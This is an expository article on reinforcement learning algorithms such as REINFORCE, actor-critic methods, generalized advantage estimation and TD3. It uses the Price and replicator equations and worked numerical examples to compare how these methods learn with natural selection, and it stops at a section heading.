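# Where value functions, temporal-difference learning and planning depart from selection in reinforcement learning

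## Reinforcement learning described as selection

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical rewards, without being shown the right answer. A learning rule makes behaviour that brought high rewards more likely in future. Engineers use the method to build programs that play board games and video games, to control robots, and to further train language models that have already learned to predict text.

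Explanations of reinforcement learning often compare it to evolution. Behaviours vary, and those that earn reward become more common, as fit variants do in a population. The comparison is close for the simplest learning rules, and in one special case the equations are the same. But many reinforcement learning systems also predict how well an action will turn out, and they learn from the prediction, or act on it, before any outcome arrives. Natural selection has no obvious counterpart to this, so how much of the comparison applies to systems that predict is an open question.

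### The basic vocabulary

The learner in reinforcement learning is called an *agent*. At each step the agent is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number) and moves to a new state. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto illustrate these terms in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods* with a bird that has to survive the months outside the breeding season. The state is the bird's energy level, the action is choosing where to feed each day, and the reward depends on whether the bird lives through the day. The places with the most food also draw the most predators, so the best choice for a starving bird may not be the best choice for a fat one.

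A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Since a good action may pay off only later, learning rules look beyond the immediate reward to the *return*, the total reward that actually follows:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. The aim of training is to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

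### From Thorndike to Skinner

The idea that success strengthens behaviour is much older than the algorithms. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats showed no sign of working out the mechanism. They found the right movement by accident and, over repeated trials, made it sooner. Thorndike generalised this into the law of effect, which holds that a response becomes more likely in a situation where it brings satisfaction and less likely where it brings discomfort. Frankenhuis and colleagues name Thorndike and B. F. Skinner as the inspiration for reinforcement learning, although they treat the modern methods as algorithms and not as a theory of how animals learn.

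Skinner, a psychologist at Harvard, studied the same kind of learning as *operant conditioning* and had compared it with natural selection since the 1950s. His best-known statement of the comparison is *Selection by Consequences* (1981), an article in *Science*. He described selection by consequences as a kind of causation "found only in living things, or in machines made by living things". It works on species through survival and reproduction, on individuals through reinforcement, and on cultures through the success of their practices. In a reprint of the article, Skinner (1984) also gave a reason for the individual level to exist. Natural selection prepares a species only for conditions like those in which it was selected. An animal that can learn new behaviour during its lifetime can cope with new surroundings, and a species that learns quickly has less need of inborn behaviour. Skinner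 remarked in *Upon Further Reflection*, as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that operant conditioning is the only one of the three processes fast enough to watch from moment to moment.

*Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* holds that selection by consequences can explain a change in behaviour only if what changes is the make-up of a population of behaviours. The members of that population are hard to identify when a single animal learns, such as a pigeon pecking at a key. They are easier to identify in a reinforcement learning policy, because it already consists of probabilities that sum to one. If an agent in some state takes the left turn with probability 0.3, left turns make up 30 per cent of what it does there.

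### The REINFORCE update

The simplest learning rule for such a policy is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams described in 1992. The agent acts for a while under its present policy and records each state, each action and the return that followed. The rule then changes the policy's adjustable numbers, or parameters, once for every recorded action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

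The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they produce. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction of parameter change that most steeply raises the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent took in state $s$. The return $G$ sets how far the parameters move in that direction, and they move in the opposite direction if $G$ is negative. The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number that keeps any one trial from changing the parameters too much.

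This update rule is a mathematical form of the law of effect. It raises an action's probability more when the return is larger, leaves it unchanged when the return is zero, and never estimates how good an untried action might have been. Averaged over many trials, the updates follow the slope, or *gradient*, of expected return with respect to the parameters, which is why REINFORCE counts as a *policy gradient* method. In practice, people subtract a typical return from $G$ before the update so that only better-than-usual actions become more likely. This reduces noise without changing the average update.

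### Two equations from evolutionary theory

Evolutionary theorists have their own equations for change in a population. The most general is the *Price equation*, after George Price, who published it in 1970. In the form that Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, derives, it reads

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Each type $i$ has a share $q_i$ of the population, a trait value $z_i$ and a relative fitness $w_i$, which is its share after the change divided by its share before. The left side is the change in the population's average trait value. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the selection term, and it is positive when types with a high trait value also have high fitness. In the transmission term, $\Delta z$ is the difference in trait value between a type's offspring and their parents, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the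 average over types, weighted by $q_i$.

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and half are 20 cm, and the tall ones leave three times as many offspring. Relative fitness is then 0.5 for the short plants and 1.5 for the tall ones, and the covariance between relative fitness and height is 2.5 cm. If every offspring grows 1 cm shorter than its parent, the transmission term is −1 cm. The average height therefore rises by 1.5 cm, from 15 to 16.5 cm.

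Frank stresses that the Price equation is only a way of writing change down. It assumes nothing about causes, so it fits any change. That objection also applies when planning and learning are redescribed as selection. The equation does, however, clearly separate changes in a population's mix from changes in its members. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, illustrates the distinction with commuters. A city's average assessment of its transport can change because more people take the train, or because people change their opinion of trains.

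The *replicator equation* covers the narrower case in which the members stay as they are and only the mix changes:

$$\dot q_i = q_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

The dot means rate of change over time, $f_i$ is the fitness of type $i$, and $\bar f$ is the population's mean fitness. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average, at a rate proportional to its current share. This is the selection term of the Price equation in continuous time, for a trait that equals 1 for type $i$ and 0 for every other type, when offspring exactly resemble their parents.

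Evolutionary game theorists normally apply such equations to populations of individuals. For example, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated populations of 200,000 agents that play simple games in random pairs while each keeps learning. For the comparison with Skinner's thesis, the population must instead be the possible actions of one agent.

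### Where the gradient and the replicator equation meet

Take the smallest possible case: one state, a few actions, and a fixed payoff $r_i$ for each action $i$. The policy keeps a score $\theta_i$ for every action and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

The expected reward is $\bar r = \sum_i \pi_i r_i$. A little calculus gives its slope with respect to each score, and a learner that climbs the slope directly changes its scores at the rate

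$$\dot\theta_i = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

That already looks like the replicator equation, but it describes the scores and not the probabilities. To get from one to the other, note that any movement of the scores moves the probabilities by $\dot\pi_i = \pi_i\,(\dot\theta_i - \sum_j \pi_j \dot\theta_j)$. Substituting the slope gives

$$\dot\pi_i = \pi_i\Big(\pi_i (r_i - \bar r) - \sum_j \pi_j^2 (r_j - \bar r)\Big)$$

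*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this rate with the replicator equation and points out the extra factor of $\pi$ inside the brackets. This factor weights each action's advantage over the average by how often the agent already takes that action.

The *natural policy gradient* removes the extra factor. An ordinary gradient step measures distance by how far the scores move. A natural gradient step measures it by how far the probabilities move, which is arguably what matters, since the scores are only bookkeeping. In the general definition, which *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) gives for softmax policies, the learner multiplies the ordinary gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a table of how sensitively the log-probabilities respond to each pair of scores. With one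 state, that matrix is $F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$. Multiplying $F$ by the list of payoffs $r$ gives $\pi_i(r_i - \bar r)$ for each action, which is exactly the ordinary gradient. So the inverse simply undoes the multiplication and leaves

$$\dot\theta_i = r_i$$

apart from a constant added to every score, which the softmax ignores. Put this into the formula for the probabilities and the result is

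$$\dot\pi_i = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This is exactly the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for a mixture of whole policies with adjustable weights, and describes the plain gradient as a "warped" version of the equation.

A case with two actions shows how large the warping is. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent takes the rewarded action with probability 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.1. Under the replicator equation, the rewarded action's probability grows at rate $0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.09$. Under the plain gradient, its score rises and the other action's score falls, each at rate 0.09, which makes its probability grow at a rate of only 0.0162. For a general probability $p$, the probability grows at rate $p(1-p)$ under the replicator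 equation and $2p^2(1-p)^2$ under the plain gradient.

| Probability of the paying action | Replicator equation (natural gradient) | Plain softmax gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0162 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | about 50 |

A larger step size would speed up the plain gradient, but no single step size would make it match the replicator equation from every starting probability, because the difference in speed depends on how rare the action is. The rewarded action's probability takes 4.4 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 under the replicator equation and 13.3 under the plain gradient. Starting from 0.01, it takes 6.8 and 61. Under the plain gradient, a rare but useful action hardly gains probability until it is no longer rare, whereas a rare but useful mutation in a large population multiplies at close to its full rate from the beginning.

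The distortion also depends on how the programmer parameterizes the policy. A comment under *Price's equation for neural networks*, a forum post that looks for a counterpart of genetic covariance in gradient training, gives the example of an agent that uses one weight instead of two scores to choose whether to act. The plain gradient then gives $p^2(1-p)^2$, or 0.0081 in the two-action example, which is half the earlier figure for the same behaviour and payoffs. The natural gradient gives 0.09 with either parameterization.

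### How much the distortion matters

REINFORCE updates from sampled actions and follows the plain gradient on average. In the two-action example, the rewarded action comes up one time in ten. When it does, the update (with a step size of 1) raises its score by 0.9 and lowers the other score by 0.9. The other nine tries return no reward and leave the scores unchanged, so the average change per try is 0.09 in each direction, as the formula requires. A sampled version of the replicator equation would have to raise the rewarded action's score by 10 on that one try to average 1 per try. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace the difference to the correction for how often the agent samples an action. This correction cancels out in the plain gradient but remains in the replicator version, where it makes the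 updates much noisier. There is therefore a practical case for the plain gradient despite its distortion, at least where trials are few.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, with fixed payoffs, the plain gradient also eventually shrinks the share of every option with less than the best payoff towards zero, just as the replicator equation does. They found that the replicator equation preserves the ratio between two equally good options, while the plain gradient shifts it further towards the one with the larger initial share. If two actions both pay 1 and have shares of 0.2 and 0.1, while the remaining 0.7 goes to an action that pays nothing, the first action's score rises at a rate of 0.14 and the second's at 0.07. A biologist who saw one of two equally fit variants gain so steadily on the other would look for a hidden advantage, but the two actions here differ only in their initial shares.

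The plain gradient does worse when payoffs change. Hennes and colleagues compared it with Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete time, in matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins 1 by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. Hedge's *regret*, the shortfall from the best single choice in hindsight, stayed nearly constant however long the game. The plain gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the learner had a third action that always lost, regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds, even with a step size tuned for each length of game. By the time the opponent switched, the plain-gradient learner had made tails so rare that its score could rise only slowly. In response, Hennes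 and colleagues built a learning rule that carries the replicator equation over to neural networks only in part, because it applies the natural gradient at the softmax output and the ordinary gradient everywhere below it.

### Four conditions for pure selection

Identifying where a learning system departs from selection requires a definition of selection strict enough to exclude some systems. Two accounts supply most of that definition. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that knowledge grows by blind variation and selective retention. In Principia Cybernetica Web's summary, the process that generates new candidates has no foresight about what they will find, and trial then removes the bad ones and keeps the good. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, quotes his claim that such a process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements".

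In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) wanted a definition that would cover genes, the immune system and operant learning without being so broad that it meant nothing, and they admitted that this is hard. Their account requires repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to replicate more than others. Genes and immune cells fit this account fairly easily, but operant learning does not, partly because it is hard to identify what replicates.

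From here on, *pure selection* means change that meets four conditions:

1. Only variants that have actually been tried gain or lose.
2. They gain or lose by their real outcomes.
3. New variants arise without regard to their merit.
4. The change consists in altered shares of the variants, and the variants themselves stay the same.

The third condition comes from Campbell's requirement that variation be blind. The first two are stricter versions of Hull, Langman and Glenn's requirement that sorting result from interaction with the environment, and the fourth amounts to setting the transmission term of the Price equation to zero. The definition is stricter than ordinary biological usage, which allows offspring to differ from their parents. It is a standard for comparison, and a process that doesn't meet it may still count as selection in a looser sense.

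REINFORCE with one state and a separate score for each action comes close to meeting all four conditions. The returns are real, the list of actions never changes, and the agent draws each action at random, with probabilities that reflect past success but no forecast for the current trial. It still departs slightly from the first condition. When the update rewards one action, it lowers the scores of the others in proportion to their probabilities, so a common action that was not tried on that trial loses more than a rare one, beyond what is needed to keep the probabilities summing to one. The departure is larger in a neural network, because the same weights serve many states and actions, and a reward for one of them shifts others that the agent has not tried.

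Each later section describes a mechanism that real systems or animals use and identifies which of the four conditions it breaks. The smallest change to REINFORCE that raises the issue is to replace the return with a learned estimate and leave the update otherwise unchanged.

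## Actor-critic methods and learned evaluation

An *actor-critic* method trains an *actor* and a *critic* together. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic judges those actions using a value function, a learned estimate of future return. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, calls the actor's half of the process "generate-and-test". The system produces alternatives, tests them and shifts towards the ones that test better. This is close to selection, but the system also has to learn the value function it uses to test them.

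The critic can estimate two kinds of value. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in that state and following the policy afterward. The difference between them is the *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Since $V(s)$ is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, the advantages in a state average to zero under the same weights. How far an actor-critic method departs from selection depends on how the learner uses these estimates.

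### A baseline to subtract from the return

The mildest use of a critic is to supply the *baseline*, the typical return that REINFORCE subtracts from $G$ to reduce noise. The critic's baseline is $V(s)$. To see why the average update stays the same, take any number $b(s)$ that may depend on the state but not on the action, and average its contribution over the actions:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

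The first step uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the baseline's contributions cancel on average across trials.

Suppose a state offers two actions with rewards of 10 and 11, and the agent takes each half the time. With a separate score for each action and a step size of 1, plain REINFORCE raises the better action's score by 5.5 when the agent takes it and lowers it by 5 when the agent takes the other. These changes average to a rise of only 0.25, though each is about twenty times that size. With a baseline of 10.5, the correct state value, the score rises by 0.25 whichever action the agent takes. With a badly wrong baseline of 20, the changes are −4.5 and +5, which again average 0.25. An error in the critic's baseline therefore makes the updates noisier without changing their average.

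The state value here corresponds to mean fitness in the replicator equation. *Survival of the Fittest* (2024) makes this mapping explicit and builds a learning rule on it: the actions in a state are the types in a population, the action value is a type's fitness, and the state value is the fitness of the state as a whole. However, subtracting the mean is required in the replicator equation because, as *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) explains, it keeps the population shares summing to one. In a softmax policy, the softmax already ensures that the action probabilities sum to one, so the baseline is optional.

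All four conditions for pure selection still hold at this point. The forecast determines whether a single reward counts for or against an action, and with the baseline of 20, each action becomes less likely whenever the agent tries it. Over many tries, though, the forecast's effect cancels out and only the real returns matter.

### A forecast in place of the outcome

Even with a perfect baseline, the return contains the results of everything that happened after the action, including later actions that had nothing to do with it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give this as the reason why the noise in policy gradients grows with the length of the task. The usual cure is to stop the clock early. The learner waits for one reward, looks at the state that the action led to and lets the critic's value for that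 state stand in for the rest of the return. The quantity that multiplies the update is then

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is the temporal-difference error, and if $V$ is correct, it equals the advantage on average.

Errors in $V$ are more serious here than in a baseline. Take a state with $V(s) = 0.5$ and no discounting. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode, so its TD error is $0.6 - 0.5 = +0.1$. Action $b$ gives no reward and leads to a state that the critic values at 1, although no reward ever follows from it. Its TD error is $0 + 1 - 0.5 = +0.5$. The update strengthens both actions, but it strengthens $b$ five times as much as $a$, even though $b$ never leads to any reward. Real returns would have given $b$ a score of −0.5.

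The mistake lasts until the critic corrects it. Suppose that each visit to the overvalued state closes a tenth of the gap between its estimated value and its true value, while $V(s)$ stays at 0.5. Then $b$ gains on each of its first seven tries, by smaller and smaller amounts, and begins to lose on the eighth. The agent receives no reward from $b$ during those seven tries, so the gains break the requirement that variants gain or lose by their real outcomes. The agent still has to try an action before the action can gain, but the amount it gains depends on the critic's estimate.

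Barto describes the same arrangement in terms of animal learning. *Primary reinforcement* is reward built in by evolution, such as food. The critic converts it into *effective reinforcement*, an immediate signal that includes predicted future reward. The actor then needs only to pursue this signal from moment to moment, which serves the long-term goal if the predictions are good. An actor trained only on immediate primary reinforcement would usually have nothing to learn from, because most actions bring none.

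This gain comes with bias, an error that more data does not average away. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, since a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited experience. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) give two requirements for a critic that introduces no bias: it must be a linear function of the gradients $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ that the policy update uses, and its parameters must minimise the squared error in its action values. But they add that a system that meets both is equivalent to one with no critic. In practice, engineers relax the second requirement and accept some bias in return for faster learning.

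A critic that estimates action values also allows a further step away from selection. The learner can ask it about every action in the state, including those that the agent did not take, and update them all together. Hennes and colleagues write this "all-actions" update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big]$$

An untried action can now gain probability, which breaks the requirement that only tried variants do so. But in one respect this makes the update resemble evolution more closely. A biological population tests all its variants in parallel each generation, whereas an agent can take only one action at a time, so the critic's predictions substitute for tests of the other actions.

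### Generalized advantage estimation

The learner does not have to choose between the whole return and a one-step forecast. It can wait for two rewards before it consults the critic, or ten, or fifty. *Generalized advantage estimation*, the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed, averages over all these waiting times, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step. The average simplifies to a discounted sum of temporal-difference errors:

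$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\lambda = 0$ only the first error remains, so the estimate is the one-step forecast. With $\lambda = 1$ each intermediate value enters one error with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave the real return minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then a baseline again, so its errors no longer bias the update.

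Suppose the episode in the example ends one step after the agent reaches the overvalued state. The critic valued that state at 1 and the agent receives no reward, so the second error is −1. The estimate for $b$ is therefore $0.5 - \lambda$, while the estimate for $a$ is 0.1 for any $\lambda$. If the episode instead ends 50 steps after the agent reaches that state, and the critic values every state in between at 1, the −1 has a weight of $\lambda^{50}$.

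| $\lambda$ | Action $a$ (pays 0.6) | Action $b$, disappointment after 1 step | Action $b$, disappointment after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 0.95 | +0.10 | −0.45 | +0.42 |
| 0.99 | +0.10 | −0.49 | −0.11 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A setting of 0.95 corrects the mistake almost fully when the truth comes out quickly and hardly at all when it comes out late.

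Schulman and colleagues tested the method on a pole-balancing task and on simulated robots, including a two-legged one with 10 powered joints that learned to run. The best values of $\lambda$ were between 0.92 and 0.99 for the pole and between 0.96 and 0.99 for the running robot. A pure one-step forecast introduced too much bias and performed poorly. When the two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, $\lambda = 0.96$ and $\lambda = 1$ worked about equally well.

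Those numbers are somewhat further from the selection end of the scale than they look. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0.96$, the values used for the four-legged robot, the weights fade over about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda) \approx 22$ steps. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so real outcomes counted for roughly the first quarter of a second after an action, in episodes that could last 20 seconds. For anything later, the policy depended mostly on the critic.

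The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the critic, using the same batch of experience for both. If they updated the critic first and it fitted the batch perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from its successes. Natural selection differs in that an organism's offspring count equally toward its fitness however predictable they were.

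### Following the critic's slope

In the methods so far, the critic supplies a number that scores an action. Barto stresses how little information such a score contains. It can indicate whether an action went well or badly but not how to change it, so the system has to try alternatives to find out. This separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where the error gives the direction in which each output should change.

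A critic built from a neural network can provide the missing direction when actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque at a robot's joint. The network is a smooth function of the action, so the learner can compute how its output would change if the action were slightly larger or smaller. Silver and colleagues turned this into the *deterministic policy gradient*. Their policy $\mu_\theta(s)$ gives a single action for each state, with no randomness, and the update is

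$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}$$

The last factor is the slope of the critic at the action the policy currently recommends. The factor before it converts a desired change in the action into a change in the policy's parameters.

Suppose there is one state, the policy's only parameter is the action itself, and the critic's value estimate is $Q(a) = -(a-2)^2$. At $a = 0$ the slope is 4. With a step size of 0.1, the policy moves to 0.4, where the slope is 3.2, then to 0.72, and reaches 1.79 after ten updates. Each update uses only the critic's slope, so the agent need not take any of these actions.

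REINFORCE can find the same direction, but it has to do so by trial. Suppose the agent draws its actions from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An action of +0.1 returns −3.61, and the rule pushes the centre by −36.1. An action of −0.1 returns −4.41 and pushes it by +44.1. The two pushes average +4, which is exactly the critic's slope. Subtracting the mean payoff of −4.01 as a baseline turns both pushes into +4. This is manageable with one action dimension, but with dozens the agent has to sample variations in all of them at once. Silver and colleagues found the largest advantage for their method in tasks with many action dimensions.

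They also proved that the agreement in this example holds for a wide class of policies, with the ordinary policy gradient approaching the deterministic one as the spread of the actions shrinks to zero. This gives the selection view some support, because both methods improve the same objective on average. But a biological population responds to selection only to the extent that it varies. In the terms of the Price equation, a policy that always takes the same action in a state has no covariance between trait and fitness, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole move from 0 to 0.4.

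Three conditions of pure selection fail here, as does the requirement of real outcomes. The agent's policy becomes an action it has never tried. Variation has a direction, because the new action arises from the critic assigning it a higher value. And the variant itself changes, whereas selection would change the shares of existing variants.

Trial and error is still necessary, because the critic has to learn its slope from actions the agent has tried. Silver and colleagues added randomness to the agent's actions so that the critic was trained on a range of them. The trials now train the critic, which in turn trains the policy. In the example, a critic that has fitted a parabola to trials near 0 will place the peak at 2, far from anything the agent has done, and the real payoff may peak elsewhere.

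*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) extended the method to deep neural networks as DDPG. *Soft actor-critic*, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, also uses the critic's slope but keeps the policy random. The policy outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the action is $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random number. Because $\varepsilon$ is drawn independently of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the critic's slope can still be passed back through the action to both of them. A bonus for randomness keeps the spread from collapsing. The individual draws are blind, as Campbell's account of selection requires, but the distribution they come from moves in the direction given by the critic's slope.

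### Why the slope needs its own accuracy

A critic's values can all be almost correct and still move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the critic in the example has a small ripple, so that it holds $-(a-2)^2 - 0.05\sin(100a)$. No value is off by more than 0.05, but the slope at $a = 0$ is now $4 - 5 = -1$, so the policy moves away from the peak. A critic that overestimates every action's value by 1,000 would not misdirect the policy, because its slopes are correct.

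Clavera, Fu and Abbeel (2020), in *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic*, make the point formally for a method that passes slopes through both a learned model of the environment and a critic. Their bound on the error in the policy's gradient depends on the errors in the model's and critic's slopes, not on the errors in the values. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) proves a similar bound for the deterministic policy gradient and concludes that one should train the critic on its slopes directly. The resulting method learned faster than a strong existing algorithm on several simulated control tasks.

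Its conference reviewers accepted the bound but had doubts about the conclusion. Training on slopes alone did not work, so the method had to keep the ordinary value error in its objective, which leaves it unclear how much each part contributes. The method also takes its target slopes from a learned model, and nothing guarantees that a model trained to predict states has accurate slopes either. One reviewer noted that the argument applies only where the policy follows the critic's slope, since errors in the values matter instead for updates like those of REINFORCE.

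### Overestimated actions

The policy moves towards actions the critic rates highly, whether they are good or just overrated. The critic's errors are therefore not random with respect to what the policy does, which makes them more of a problem than random errors would be.

The effect appears whenever a learner picks the best of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased, but the higher of the two is +1 three times out of four, so the best action seems to be worth 0.5 on average. With ten such actions, the average rises to 0.998.

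A policy that climbs a slope never takes an explicit maximum, so it was less obvious that the same thing would happen. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it does. Compare two small steps from the current policy: one up the critic's slope, giving $\pi_{\text{critic}}$, and one up the slope of the true action values, giving $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Write $\hat Q$ for the critic's average estimate of a policy's actions and $Q$ for their true average value. Then

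$$\hat Q(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{critic}})$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi_{\text{critic}}$ took the step with the highest value under the critic, and the last because $\pi_{\text{true}}$ took the step with the highest true value. The middle one assumes that the critic does not underestimate the value of $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic overestimates the value of the policy it has just helped to produce.

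A single update may add little overestimation, but the critic learns partly from its own estimates of later states, so an overestimate spreads back to earlier states, and the policy comes to favour actions that lead to the overestimated states. To check whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on two simulated walking tasks for a million steps. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the returns the policy collected over 1,000 episodes.

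Fujimoto and colleagues' main remedy for overestimation is to train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates as the learning target. In the example with two worthless actions, this changes the apparent value of the best action from +0.5 to −0.125, if the critics' errors are independent. They prefer this slight underestimation to overestimation because a policy moves towards overrated actions and spreads the error, whereas it avoids underrated ones. By the same reasoning, however, the agent may seldom try an underrated action and so seldom learn that it was good. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) sets out to correct the underestimation that the paired critics introduce.

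The complete algorithm, TD3, has three more safeguards. It computes learning targets from slowly changing copies of the networks, updates the policy less often than the critics so that the estimates have time to settle, and adds a little noise to the actions in the targets. The noise forces neighbouring actions to have similar values, which flattens narrow peaks like the ripple above. TD3 outperformed the leading methods of the time on seven simulated control tasks.

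Outside language models, actor-critic methods are still a standard choice for control problems. Proximal policy optimization, which engineers commonly use to train walking robots in simulation, normally estimates advantages with generalized advantage estimation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that must handle new tasks without further practice, builds its own methods on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm from 2018. The thesis is one example of continued use, not evidence that the design outperforms its rivals. Some widely used methods for training language models have dropped the critic, as a later section describes.

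### Actor-critics rewritten as evolving populations

John Holland, known for his work on genetic algorithms, argued in 1975 that learning and evolution are the same kind of adaptive process. In *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference*, Westerdale (2024) proves that this holds even for simple actor-critic systems, whose learned critics had seemed to be an obstacle to the claim, provided one chooses the right population. The members of that population are *strings*, sequences of transitions from one state to the next, rather than single actions. A string's share of the population is how often it occurs in the agent's behaviour.

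Each string $\sigma$ has a frequency $\varphi_\sigma$ and a value $\upsilon_\sigma$. The value adds up the payoffs along the string, each measured relative to the agent's long-run average, together with the above-average or below-average payoffs that tend to come before and after it. Including the payoffs that come before is the unusual step. Learning algorithms ignore them, since all the choices open to an agent in a given state share the same past. Once they are in the sum, a policy update that favours better-than-average transitions turns out to be equivalent to

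$$\dot\varphi_\sigma = K\,\varphi_\sigma\,\upsilon_\sigma$$

where $K$ is the learning rate. This is the replicator equation for strings, with mean fitness already subtracted. It applies to strings of every length simultaneously, much as selection changes the frequencies of genes and of longer stretches of DNA together. (In organisms, sexual recombination disturbs the pattern for the longer stretches.)

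That result assumes a critic with correct values. Westerdale then finds that the equation still holds with a biased critic, but with false payoffs in place of the real ones. A state's false payoff is the critic's value for that state minus the average value of the states that follow it. If the critic values a state at 1 and the states after it at 0, the false payoff is 1, whatever the state's real payoff. The strings evolve exactly as they would if the false payoffs were real. Under this rule, the agent's average payoff never falls if the critic is correct, but it can fall, and may keep falling, if the critic is biased.

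The errors have a pattern, which is easiest to see in a *bucket brigade*, Holland's scheme in which each behavioural rule has a single value and passes part of it back to the rule that acted before. Suppose one rule leads equally often to two states, one with a reward of 1 and one with no reward, and that the agent has the same options from both. Because the critic has only one value for the rule, it credits each state with 0.5. The total is right, but strings of rules that pass through the unrewarded state get half the credit that the other strings should have received. Westerdale calls such strings *freeloaders*, and points out that evolutionary biologists have the same problem with organisms that live off the contributions of others. Engineers can reduce freeloading, but Westerdale judges that it generally persists because it is inherent in temporal-difference learning.

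The proof shows that a learned critic preserves the form of selection, since shares still change in proportion to the shares themselves and to a value. This supports the selection view if the view concerns only that form, but not if it also requires the value to be a real outcome. In the earlier example, strings that contain action $b$ spread because the critic credits them with a reward that nobody receives. A freeloading organism differs because the offspring it raises are real, even though others produced the resources it uses to raise them.

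The proof also holds only when the actor and the critic use the same features of the situation, the critic is a linear function of those features, and learning is slow enough for the critic to keep up with the changing policy. The environment must be deterministic, because Westerdale's analysis does not extend directly to environments with chance in them. The proof does not cover deep networks or the deterministic policy gradient, which adjusts a single action along a gradient and has no alternative actions whose shares could change.

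## Temporal-difference learning from predicted outcomes

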